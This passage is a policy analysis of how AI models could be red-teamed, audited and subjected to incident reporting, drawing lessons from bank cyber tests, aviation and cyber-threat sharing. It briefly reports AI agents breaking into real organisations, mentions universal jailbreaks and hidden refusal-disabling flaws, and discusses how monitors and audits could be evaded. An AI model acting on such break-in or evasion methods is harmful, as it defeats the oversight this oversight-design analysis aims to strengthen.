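Bank regulators already know how to run that kind of test. Britain's scheme, CBEST, had its tenth anniversary in 2024, according to the Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024). Specialists first study which criminals or foreign states might plausibly attack a particular bank, and how. Hired hackers then imitate those attacks on the bank's live systems.

The European Central Bank (ECB) published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in May 2018. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has since made such tests compulsory for the banks and other financial firms that regulators select, at least once every three years unless the regulator changes the interval. It has applied since January 2025. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) describes who does what:

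- a small control team inside the bank manages the test and keeps it secret;
- an outside company researches the likely attackers;
- the red team carries out the attack;
- the blue team, the bank's ordinary defenders, doesn't know that a test is under way;
- a test manager from the authorities checks that everyone follows the rules.

The ECB gives the bank an attestation if it has run the test properly. If it hasn't, the ECB can withhold the attestation or make the bank start again. A bank can therefore do badly against the hackers and still receive the attestation. This approach would be useful for AI, where people can more easily agree on what counts as a serious test than on what counts as a safe model. The danger is that customers could take an attestation to mean that the bank or model did well in the test.

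The British tests find many weaknesses. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* covers 13 tests in which the attackers used 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per test. Many exploited basic mistakes, such as passwords kept in spreadsheets, computers without security updates, and helpdesks that did not properly check callers' identities. The banks had rated their own ability to gather and use intelligence about attackers above target in every category. That is a narrower skill than keeping attackers out, but the contrast is a good reason not to rely on self-assessment.

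It's a bit discouraging that testers were still finding passwords in spreadsheets after a decade of CBEST. The tests may have done little to change habits, or the banks may have fixed old mistakes while new staff made new ones. The Bank of England doesn't publish how often attackers succeeded in earlier years, how many faults firms fixed or how much money the fixes saved, so outsiders can't tell which happened. The Bank does warn that quick fixes can leave the underlying cause in place, which suggests that some repairs don't last. It tells firms to check that a repair has reduced the risk, and encourages them to hire a different testing company each time, since new testers bring new methods.

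The best evidence of reduced harm comes from a cyber stress test, an exercise related to red-teaming but distinct from it. In 2024 the ECB asked banks to show how they would recover from a fictional attack that had already succeeded. Cyprus Mail's *ECB cyber test sparks major shift in bank defences* (2026) describes a study which found that real cyber incidents then became only slightly less frequent, but the financial damage they caused fell significantly. Banks that received on-site inspections or detailed findings increased their investment in security, while banks under lighter scrutiny showed no significant change.

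This evidence is unusually good for the field because it compares banks with each other and covers losses as well as faults. The ECB had also ruled out punishing weak banks with higher capital requirements or publishing their individual results, so neither can explain the change. But supervisors don't choose which banks to watch closely at random, and the large ones they watch most may have been planning to spend more anyway. If the result holds up, it suggests that a test without follow-up changes very little, and it is unknown what CAISI did after most of its AI evaluations.

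A bank-style test could also check whether a developer's staff notice warning signs and report them to someone who can act, which current red-teaming mostly doesn't test. OpenAI's staff, for example, failed to connect the warning signs before the break-ins of summer 2026. A government could arrange with two or three senior people at a developer to have an in-house AI agent misbehave in a controlled way, without telling the staff who monitor it.

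### Pilots who report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. They reported it, and United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about it.

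The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by setting up a national reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could take away their licences, so NASA took over the scheme in 1976 and ran it as the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA cannot punish pilots. It anonymises each report, looks for urgent hazards, sends out alerts and puts reports in a public database.

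In return for reporting, pilots get a promise that the FAA won't use their reports against them, unless the reports concern accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it will generally waive the penalty for a pilot who filed a report within ten days, as long as the violation was accidental and the pilot has had no other violation in the past five years. The FAA can still record the violation. Filing a report therefore doesn't protect a reckless pilot from penalties, and AI incident reporting would need roughly the same compromise.

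People have filed more than two million reports, so they evidently use the protection. But NASA warns that the reports can't show how common a hazard is, because people choose what to report. A rise in reports could mean that flying has become more dangerous or that more pilots have learned about the waiver.

Flying in the United States has become far safer since 1976, and the reporting system is only one of the likely reasons. The TWA crash also led the FAA to require an alarm that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground, and training, engines and air traffic control improved as well. The reporting system's alerts have led to repairs of specific hazards, so it very likely saved lives, but nobody can say how many.

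The story of the two airlines has a close parallel in AI. OpenAI publicly described break-ins by its models, which led Anthropic to find break-ins by its own. United's warning, by contrast, never left the company. A body like NASA could circulate such warnings without waiting for a company to publish them, but it would still struggle to keep the company anonymous.

The FAA's waiver of penalties would also need some changes to work for AI. It gives pilots a strong reason to report because the FAA can take away their licences. AI engineers have no such licence and are more likely to fear punishment by their employers, which the government can't waive. They would need protection against being sacked, and the company would need its own reason to report.

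### Cyber-threat sharing since 2015

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers companies legal protection instead of anonymity. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains that companies can share signs of a cyberattack with the federal government or each other without facing certain lawsuits, including antitrust claims. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, runs a free system through which members' computers automatically exchange these "indicators", such as the address of a server that hackers are using.

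GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) credits the law with improving the exchange of information, and notes that organisations outside the federal government had no readily available way to share it before. Participation in the system has since collapsed, according to *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a review by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general.

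| Year | Participating organisations | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The near-recovery by 2024 in the last column came mostly from one cybersecurity company, which joined that March and supplied 89% of the indicators in the public collection and 83% of those in the federal one. The fall in 2022 also came from a single contributor, a federal agency that had been supplying about nine million indicators and stopped because of what The Record describes as unspecified security concerns about moving the data. The inspector general also blamed CISA for having no strategy to recruit and keep members.

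The system costs about $1 million a month to run. If it cost the same in 2023 and 2024, the cost per indicator fell from about $11 to just over $1, but almost all of that apparent gain in efficiency came from one new member. An AI incident office could show a similar trend by counting every blocked jailbreak as a report.

Sharing more cyber threat indicators doesn't help if recipients can't use them. DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) found that most indicators lacked enough context to act on, according to the agencies and companies interviewed. A defender who receives only a server address doesn't know who is using it, what they want or whether blocking it would cut off an innocent customer. The inspector general's earlier review, covering 2017 and 2018, was harsher, concluding that the information was not good enough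 to be effective in reducing cyber threats.

Later reviews are more favorable. Intelligence Community OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) found that sharing had improved in 2023 and 2024 and that agencies generally passed on information in a timely and adequate way. But Congress had asked the inspectors general to check matters such as policies, privacy and timeliness, so the report's main findings don't estimate how many attacks the sharing stopped. The Homeland Security inspector general also asked 135 members for their views. The ten who replied found the system useful, but so few replies are weak evidence that members in general did.

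The law expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since alternated between short renewals and lapses. It is due to expire again on 11 December 2026 (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The House version of the annual defence bill would renew it for ten years, but the Senate version would not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has refused to support a long renewal without new limits on officials' contacts with social media companies.

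The gaps in legal protection offer a rough test of how much it matters. Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" without a long-term law, though the uncertainty may have put off newcomers. Companies that already trusted each other apparently kept sharing. But they may have expected Congress to restore the protection, so they might share less if it ended permanently.

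Daniel thinks the existing law could cover much of what AI companies need to share, but he would like Congress to add newer problems such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Legal protection alone would leave AI with the same weakness as CISA's system, and probably a worse one, because there are so few frontier developers that the government could lose a large share of its information if one left.

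### How far the comparison with AI holds

Nuclear plants and the largest EU banks face these tests about once every three years. If AI models' time horizons doubled every four months, as METR earlier estimated, they would grow about 500-fold in that time. A report on a three-year-old model would therefore be of little use for overseeing current ones.

Bank software also changes all the time, but the tests remain useful because they examine the people and procedures around it. A developer that is good at spotting a misbehaving agent this year will probably still be fairly good at it next year, even if every model has changed. Governments could therefore test companies' monitoring and incident response once a year, and test each important model for dangerous abilities before release. They would need to repeat the yearly test sooner if a company replaced its human monitors with AI ones.

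Scale makes the failure rates hard to compare. If one nuclear plant has poor guards, a saboteur still has to find out which plant it is, travel there and risk being shot. Once someone publishes a universal jailbreak for Halyard, anyone with an account can use it the same evening. A 6% failure rate might therefore be tolerable for plant security but disastrous for Halyard. Scale also makes testing more valuable, because one fix can protect every user of a model that the developer hosts. TSA had to retrain tens of thousands of screeners, while Halyard's developer could install a better filter overnight, although a bad update would spread just as quickly.

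Banks and AI developers also have different incentives. A bank that ignores its testers may lose its own money, but if a developer ignores a biological risk, most of the possible harm would fall on other people. AI testing may therefore need firmer enforcement than bank testing to achieve the same result. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compared seven American security regimes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It concluded that a regime needs capable leadership, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance and a way to enforce it, and works less well if any of these is weak. Red-teaming and reporting mostly provide the verification. The study is about securing AI companies against theft and misuse, and it judges the older regimes by whether firms complied, so it can't show how much harm those regimes prevented.

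The most common objection to the comparison is that these industries have clear standards for passing a test and AI doesn't. A guard either stops the attackers or fails to, but nobody has settled how many hours it should take to jailbreak a model or how much help with a virus is too much.

Regulators in these industries also started without settled standards. The FAA ran its first reporting scheme for about a year before it had to hand the job to NASA. The nuclear exercises began before Congress required them, and the NRC later changed both the simulated attackers and the scoring. Britain was testing banks in 2014, four years before TIBER-EU existed and 11 years before the EU's detailed legal standards for such tests took effect. Early testers learned how to design good tests from the flaws in their first ones, which is a convincing argument against waiting for agreed standards before governments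 test AI.

The example of CBEST is less convincing as a defence of relying on early tests. CBEST could draw on an established profession of security testers, and problems such as weak passwords had known fixes, whereas many flaws in AI do not. Regulators also had a decade to improve, while attackers' abilities grew fairly slowly. AI testers will need to learn much faster, which would be easier if every team recorded its attackers' skills, time, access and success rate in the same way from the start.

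## What experts agree on and what they do not know

There is little direct evidence that red-teaming or reporting makes frontier AI safer, so people who argue for them often cite surveys of experts. These surveys show very broad support for both. Experts agree much less about whether companies should be required to do either, and no survey measures how much either would reduce risk.

### The 2023 survey

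*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey, run in April and May 2023, that 51 of 92 invited specialists answered (55%). About half of the respondents worked at "AGI labs", companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that aim to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that would match people at a wide range of intellectual tasks.

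Respondents rated 50 statements about what AGI labs should do. The scale ran from −2 for "strongly disagree" through 0 for "neither agree nor disagree" to 2 for "strongly agree", and the averages leave out anyone who answered "I don't know". On third-party model audits, 43 people strongly agreed, seven somewhat agreed and one somewhat disagreed:

(43 × 2 + 7 × 1 − 1) / 51 = 1.80

Governance audits, which examine how a company makes decisions, averaged 1.34. Only 37 people rated them because the question was optional.

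| AGI labs should... | Mean | Share who agreed | Mean among lab staff | Mean among academics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission third-party model audits before deployment | 1.80 | 98% | 1.80 | 1.82 |
| Commission external red teams before deployment | 1.76 | 98% | 1.76 | 1.82 |
| Report accidents and near misses to governments and other labs | 1.72 | 96% | 1.71 | 1.73 |
| Commission third-party governance audits | 1.34 | 86% | 1.30 | 1.57 |
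| Register large training runs with a government | 1.06 | 78% | 0.87 | 1.64 |
| Treat internal use of models much like a public release | 0.97 | 78% | 1.10 | 1.17 |
| Notify a government before deployment | 0.90 | 73% | 0.55 | 1.45 |

Lab staff and academics gave nearly identical answers about red teams, model audits and accident reports. They differed most on telling a government about a model in advance, but the groups were small and none of these gaps was statistically significant. The low score for internal use now looks unfortunate, because the worst incidents of summer 2026 involved models that companies were still training or testing.

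The scores are less impressive given that all 50 practices had a positive average. The overall mean was 1.39, and respondents disagreed in only 4.5% of their ratings. The median respondent took 11 minutes, or roughly 15 seconds per statement. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording raised agreement, and regard this as a good starting point for working out the details.

Every statement was also about what labs should do, so someone could strongly agree that labs should hire outside red teams and still oppose a law requiring it.

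### Ratings of effectiveness

Uuk and colleagues came closer to the question that matters for policy by asking 76 experts whether each of 27 measures would reduce systemic risks from general-purpose AI, such as disruption of critical infrastructure or help with weapons of mass destruction.

Incident reporting and security information-sharing, which the survey treated as one measure, ranked highest. Between 70% and 91% of experts agreed that it would be effective, depending on the risk. The range was 62–87% for pre-deployment third-party audits and 70–86% for pre-deployment risk assessments. More than 40% of experts included each of these three measures in their preferred combination. At least 91% thought each of the 27 measures was technically feasible.

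For at least one risk, 38% of the experts did not agree that outside audits would help, even under the survey's generous assumptions about companies and regulators. That is much more doubt than in the 2023 survey, probably because endorsing an audit is easier than saying it would reduce a particular danger.

### Whether opinion has moved

Researchers have since run several Delphi studies, in which experts give anonymous ratings and reasons, read each other's, and then revise their own. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) surveyed 24 US experts in three rounds in January and February 2025. The experts assessed how desirable and feasible 11 categories of law and policy were as ways to make a catastrophe less likely.

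Participants were not optimistic about most of the categories. They considered mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on who can do what to be among the least promising. The most promising were voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks. By the last round, participants had become more sceptical that most categories were feasible.

Experts were asked different questions in 2023 and 2025, so this does not necessarily mean that support for audits has collapsed. In 2023 they said that labs should commission audits, and in 2025 a different and smaller group doubted a law that would force labs to do so. Both groups could be right. The timing probably also affected the 2025 answers, since President Trump revoked the federal reporting duty during the first month of the study. The 2025 group thought comprehensive federal action unlikely for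 five to ten years. They might answer differently now that AI agents have broken into real organisations and Congress has several bills to choose from, but nobody has published a repeat of the study.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger Delphi study of 272 experts, conducted in late 2025. It comes closest to an expert estimate of what mitigation would achieve. The experts considered the chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They put it at 21.5% if governments and companies carried on as usual, and at 12% with "pragmatic" mitigations.

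The cut of nearly half is limited evidence for oversight, because the experts were not rating red-teaming or reporting. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short and warn that different experts may have imagined different policies. They also describe the percentages as a summary of belief, which nobody has calibrated against real frequencies. A person who answers the same question again with mitigations added will almost always give a lower number.

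Surveys could be more informative if they made people choose between priorities. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) reports a two-round study of 29 European experts, few of them from industry, conducted in mid-2024. The study was designed to expose disagreement, partly by having the experts rank issues. A similar exercise could give experts a fixed budget and ask how much they would move from testing to reporting.

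There is no good evidence that expert opinion about red-teaming and information-sharing themselves has changed since 2023. Newer work adds doubt about whether governments can or should make them compulsory.

### What agreement is worth

Experts' agreement that a company should do something doesn't measure how well it works. An expert can strongly agree that companies should red-team because they think it cuts a risk by half, or because they think it cuts the risk by 1% at little cost.

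Experts who recommend "testing and auditing" may not mean the same thing by it. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) collected mitigations from 13 documents and found testing and auditing in 12 of them, more than any other subcategory. That subcategory ranges from a company's internal checks to outside audits. Whistleblower protection made up less than 1% of the mitigations. The paper cautions that how often documents mention a measure doesn't show how important it is.

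Selection bias is a problem for the survey, but a smaller one for its red-teaming result than it first appears. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they probably favoured experts they knew, and people who like safety measures may be more likely to answer a survey about them. But 50 of the 51 respondents supported external red teams. If all 41 people who didn't reply had opposed them, 54% of those invited would still have been in favour. The result is much weaker evidence of what people who weren't invited think, such as nuclear inspectors and bank supervisors, who have seen how testing regimes work in practice.

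Surveys in this field generally include few people with government experience. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked 53 specialists to rate research areas in AI reliability and security. Of the 43 who gave their background, only one worked mainly in government.

Some respondents also knew little about what they were rating. In the 2023 survey, a quarter answered "I don't know" about enterprise risk management, a standard practice in large companies. Nobody gave that answer about red-teaming, yet no respondent could have seen results from AISI or CAISI, because neither existed yet. Later respondents have had little more evidence to use, because most of the detailed findings are still confidential. If 76 experts have all read the same few public accounts, their answers provide far less evidence than 76 independent judgments would.

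Expert judgement is still a reasonable guide for governments that have to make decisions without experiments. Experts know which failures have already happened and can rule out measures that are obviously impractical. A Delphi study also reduces the pressure to agree with whoever is most senior. The surveys are therefore useful for choosing what to try first, especially when a government can easily reverse the decision, but they don't justify a permanent programme of a particular size, because nobody asked the experts how large the effect would be.

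Researchers could also test how well experts predict red-teaming results. Before AISI attacks its next set of safeguards, researchers could ask 50 specialists how many hours it will take to find a universal jailbreak, then compare the answers with the actual time. After ten such questions, a government would have some idea whose judgement to trust, and whether lab staff or academics predict more accurately.

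### How many serious flaws tests miss

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) separates problems that lack scientific consensus from problems where people agree on what to do but do it badly. Red-teaming has both kinds of problem, and although nearly everyone wants it, nobody knows what share of serious flaws it misses.

The most direct study would plant flaws for testers to find. Halyard's developer could make a copy of the model that it never sells and hide 20 flaws in it, such as a phrase that switches off refusals or a file type that the filters skip. The testers would know that the copy contained planted flaws, but not how many or what kind.

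Suppose testers found 12 of 20 deliberately created flaws. Their detection rate would be 60%, but with so few flaws the 95% confidence interval would run from about 36% to 81%. If they found 60 of 100, the interval would narrow to about 50% to 70%. Several testing bodies could share the work of creating 100 flaws.

Engineers can only plant flaws they can imagine, and the flaws testers miss may be ones nobody imagined. Including real flaws that outsiders found in earlier models after release would help, because pre-release testers missed those. Unpublished flaws would be best, since testers would not have read about them.

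A different approach needs no planting. Two teams test the same model without seeing each other's results, and the overlap gives an estimate of the total. Biologists count fish in a lake in much the same way. If one team finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and ten are the same, the estimate is:

20 × 15 / 10 = 30 flaws

Together the teams found 25 flaws, so about five remain. The formula assumes that a flaw found by one team is no more likely than any other to be found by the second team, which is doubtful. If Halyard had ten easy flaws that every team finds and 60 hard ones that each team has a one-in-six chance of finding, each team would find about 20 and they would share about 12. The formula would then give a total of 33, when the true number is 70.

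The estimate is therefore best treated as a minimum, but it would still be useful. Companies already give several outside teams access to the same model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), CAISI and AISI both tested GPT-5 for cyber, biological and chemical risks. The longest continuous access any outside tester had was between two and three weeks. If two teams recorded their findings separately and compared them only at the end, the study would add little to the cost of the tests.

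### What government testers add

A government team may find 30 flaws that the developer already knew about. To check for this, the developer could give an independent party a sealed list of known flaws before the government's test begins. Any flaw missing from the list would be new to the developer.

The developer might still have found the new flaws itself a few weeks later. The testers could check this with a small experiment on minor flaws, though nobody should try it with a flaw that could help someone make a weapon. Suppose 18 of the 30 flaws are new and none is dangerous. The testers report nine straight away, chosen at random, and hold the other nine back for a month. If the developer finds seven of those nine without help, the government mostly helped it find flaws sooner, but if it finds only one, the government provided something the company lacked.

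Keeping the list of known weaknesses sealed would conflict with the useful practice of telling testers about them, and testers who can't see the list will waste time on obvious attacks. One solution is to give the list to half the team and compare what each half finds, which would also show how much the list helps.

Companies would have to agree to more outside scrutiny than they usually do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 25% on third-party replication because its framework committed it to external red-teaming but not to letting outsiders conduct or audit its other evaluations.

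### How often companies should report

California's quarterly schedule for reports on in-house risks is a reasonable guess at the best interval. That interval depends on how long officials have between a company learning a fact and the decision the fact affects.

Suppose that gap is 20 days, that new facts turn up at random times and that reports are instantaneous. Reporting every 90 days would convey a new fact before the decision 22% of the time, and reporting every 30 days would do so 67% of the time. A report triggered by the fact could always arrive in time, but only if someone at the company recognised the fact's importance.

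Nobody has published how long the gap usually is. A developer could measure it by using last year's records to compare the dates of its 30 most important decisions about in-house models with the dates when the relevant facts first appeared. That would take a few staff a few weeks. A government could then have each company alternate between monthly and quarterly reports, in random order, and count how often officials acted on them. Monthly reports might only repeat the previous month's information.

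Simulations would be a quicker way to test whether more frequent reporting helps officials. RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government’s Regulatory Toolkit* drew on five tabletop exercises to study what business and civil society can do about AI risks. In a similar exercise, two groups of officials could face the same unfolding crisis, one with weekly reports and the other with quarterly ones. The exercise would show what officials can do with timely information, but not whether a real company would provide it.

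### Whether compulsion makes companies less candid

A legal duty to report incidents might produce more reports but less honest ones, because lawyers would write them. To tell whether it does, researchers need to know how many incidents actually happened, not just how many were reported.

A company may also have an innocent reason for not reporting an incident. OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a public library of software, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The institute thinks uncertainty about what the law covers may be part of the reason, and it recommends both a broader reading of the Act and stronger incentives for voluntary reports.

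An independent reviewer could search a company's test logs for reportable incidents, then compare them with what the company reported. Incidents are too rare for a random sample to work. At the rate Anthropic found in July, about one test run in 23,500, a sample of 10,000 runs would have about a 65% chance of containing no incidents. The reviewer would have to search all the logs by machine and check the suspicious ones by hand.

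New York's reporting duty starts on 1 January 2027, so researchers can compare logs and reports from before and after. But the law will apply to every large developer at once, which will make its effect hard to separate from that of anything else that changes that winter. A federal agency with the power to write its own rules could run a better test by making different kinds of incident reportable in a random order. If companies became less forthcoming about each kind just after they were required to report it, the requirement would be the likely cause.

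Either study would need definitions that stay the same. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), which draws on consultations with 42 AI risk and safety professionals, aims to identify clear, measurable types of incident and estimate how their frequency changes. Without such a framework, a rise in reports could simply mean that a legislature had changed its definitions.

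Engineers and government testers also share candid information in informal conversations, not only in formal reports. An anonymous survey of both groups, repeated every six months, could show whether those conversations largely stop once a reporting duty begins.

### What it costs

OpenAI spent more than 5,000 hours testing its safeguards in 2025. At $200 an hour, that would have cost over $1 million, not counting computing or the engineers who fixed the flaws. Neither AISI nor CAISI has published comparable figures for any single test.

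Measuring the cost of each lasting fix would require only simple records. Testers and developers would record their hours, computing costs and any days the test delayed a release, and a later check would show which fixes had lasted. If a test cost $600,000 and led to six lasting fixes that the developer would not otherwise have made, each fix would have cost $100,000. The cost of a delay is harder to estimate because the developer has an incentive to exaggerate it.

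Testers should also record when they found each flaw and how much harm it could do. Suppose a three-week test costs $150,000 a week and finds ten flaws in the first week, four in the second and one in the third. The cost per flaw rises from $15,000 to $37,500 and then to $150,000. An official looking only at those numbers would cancel the third week, which would be a serious mistake if that week's flaw was a universal jailbreak for questions about viruses.

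## How the evaluations should be audited

Anyone who wants to know what a test cost, or how many flaws it missed, has to rely on somebody's records, and most of those records belong to the developer. An auditor checks whether they are reliable, and needs to find out:

- whether the testers chose a realistic threat;
- whether their elicitation was good enough;
- whether they tested the same model, with the same settings, that customers received;
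- whether they reported all their results, including the awkward ones;
- whether anyone fixed what they found and checked that the fix worked.

### An audit of Halyard, from scope to opinion

Suppose Halyard's developer claims in a short published safety report that the model gives novices no meaningful help in growing a dangerous virus. In the developer's tests, Halyard answered 82 of 200 laboratory questions correctly (41%). The developer had decided beforehand to treat a score above 50% as a warning sign. Its red team spent 120 hours trying to extract a complete set of instructions and failed. The developer then hires an audit firm, which sends six people for eight weeks.

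In the first week, before opening any logs, the auditors write down the exact claim, the version on sale and what evidence they will accept as adequate, so that they can't lower their standard later. The developer refuses to let them examine Halyard's in-house successor. The auditors accept this limit but will have to disclose it.

When the team's biologist considers the threat, she notices that all 200 questions are plain text, although Halyard can also read photographs. A novice whose cell culture had died would probably photograph it and ask what went wrong. The auditors can't build a good photographic test in eight weeks, so they record the gap.

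They then repeat 60 of the questions exactly as the developer asked them. Halyard gets 24 right, or 40%, so the company seems to have reported its score honestly. But to save money, the company had switched off web search and cut Halyard's reasoning short, while paying customers get search and the normal amount of reasoning. With both, Halyard gets 118 of the 200 questions right, or 59%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 66%, so the score is unlikely to be above the company's warning level by luck.

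Next the auditors compare digital fingerprints of the model files and find that the developer tested a version six weeks older than the one on sale. They put the questions to the current version, which scores 61%. The developer should have noticed the mismatch, but it hardly affects this result.

Checking for missing results is harder than confirming reported ones. An auditor who picks results from the report and finds them in the logs has shown only that the reported tests took place. To find omissions, the auditor has to start from records that the safety team didn't write, such as computing bills, and check whether the report covers every session in them. Suppose the bills show 14 red-teaming sessions and the report covers 11. The auditor might find that two of the missing sessions crashed, and that in the third, a tester got usable instructions for one difficult step, but a manager left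 the result out because the instructions weren't complete.

The red team also recorded nine flaws, and engineers marked seven of them as fixed. The auditors retest all seven and find that two can still be exploited.

The developer gets a week to correct mistakes in the draft. The developer shows that the auditors tried one of the two attacks on a server that had never received the fix, so the auditors withdraw that finding. The developer also argues that no novice would set Halyard up as the auditors did, but the auditors reject this because search is on by default.

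Financial auditors can give a clean opinion, a qualified one that notes a limited problem, an adverse one when the accounts are misleading, or no opinion if they couldn't get enough evidence. Halyard's auditors give an adverse opinion. They write that the evidence does not support the company's claim and that Halyard exceeds the company's own warning level with ordinary tools. They also state that they did not examine photographs or in-house models.

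They have shown only that the developer hasn't demonstrated that Halyard is safe, not that it is dangerous. METR (2026) made the same distinction in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The case relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". If METR had seen only the original report, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It agreed because later evidence, including its own tests, showed that the model couldn't do the research. A summary saying only that METR agreed would leave out its assessment of the evidence, which was the most useful part of the review.

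### How much confidence an audit can support

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) so that readers know how far to trust a result. At higher levels, auditors see more, stay longer and accept fewer of the company's claims without checking them.

| Level | Length and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
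| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several model versions through a programming interface, some internal documents | Dangers that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in the company's documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to model internals, sample logs, decision records, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked results; practices that differ from policy | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
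| AAL-3, high | Several years; all models and their weights, constant monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Collusion; tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections, several audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

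An AAL-1 auditor can conclude only that a short look at one system found no glaring problems. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and could write, for example, that it had reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its own release rules. An AAL-3 conclusion is very likely to be true, but someone who believed the company would exploit any chance to cheat still wouldn't rely on it when the stakes were very high. AAL-4 is meant for such cases, and Brundage and colleagues compare it to checking compliance with an arms control treaty. They suggest that the United States and China might one day need it to verify an agreement on AI safety.

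The biggest difference is between the second and third levels, because the lower two mostly assume the company is honest. Halyard's auditors found the missing sessions because the developer gave them its real computing bills. A developer that wanted to deceive them could have run the embarrassing tests on a separate account.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought heavy investment might make AAL-3 possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but they were very uncertain.

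Nobody has measured how many problems an audit at each level catches, so the levels are informed guesses. Several people who wrote the paper also work for organisations that would do the auditing. Two firms could audit the same developer separately and compare their conclusions, which would show whether a level means the same thing to different auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest using such agreement as a measure of quality.

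Their case for auditing a whole company is stronger. An audit of Halyard alone would miss customised versions and later changes to the model's settings. The developer could also protect its public service well but leave the model weights poorly secured, and a thief who stole them could run Halyard without any of the safeguards the auditors had approved.

Audit conclusions should also expire. Brundage and colleagues want each one to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings, and to lapse when those conditions change. Auditors could examine a company's management once or twice a year, review each major release when it happens, and use software to watch for smaller changes in between.

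### Why ordinary customer access is too little

At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators could use a model only through its programming interface, according to Brundage and colleagues. This kind of access costs little and needs no special contract.

But an auditor with customer access couldn't have done most of the work on Halyard, because the missing sessions and the unsuccessful fix were in internal records. The auditor also couldn't have confirmed that the model behind the interface was the one the developer had tested. An auditor with access to the weights can retrain a model slightly, which may bring out a hidden ability.

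The developer can also read whatever the auditor types. If it trains the next model on the auditor's questions, the scores will become meaningless. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on this material without permission. Auditors can also plant distinctive strings in their questions and later check whether a model has memorised them. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has worked with Anthropic and AISI to try out secure hardware that protects both sides' secrets during a test, but only on small models that weren't in commercial use.

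Auditors need access to people as well as documents. Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that auditors primarily need access to people, and that giving them a million documents has the same effect as giving them none. In the Halyard example, only the manager could have explained why the third session was missing.

### What an evaluation report has to disclose

The AI Evaluator Forum has produced a first standard for outside evaluations, AEF-1. As Brundage and colleagues describe it, an evaluation report should disclose who did the work, what it covered, what limits the company put on access, and what the evaluators were not allowed to publish. Evaluators must also disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the company. Their pay can't depend on the result, and they must be free to choose their own methods.

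A standard like this makes a weak test easier to recognise, because readers will know if a developer gave its evaluators three days and the public version of the model. But the evaluators could follow every rule and still ask the wrong questions. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no generally accepted criteria are detailed enough to judge the substance of a frontier AI audit. They propose that auditors state their level of assurance, explain their reasoning, list what they left out and recommend fixes. Another auditor with the same access should be able to repeat the main steps.

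### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence about auditors' independence comes from the state of Gujarat in western India, which required certain factories to have private auditors measure their pollution. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 factories, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

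Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit on particulates, a type of air pollution, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the limit.

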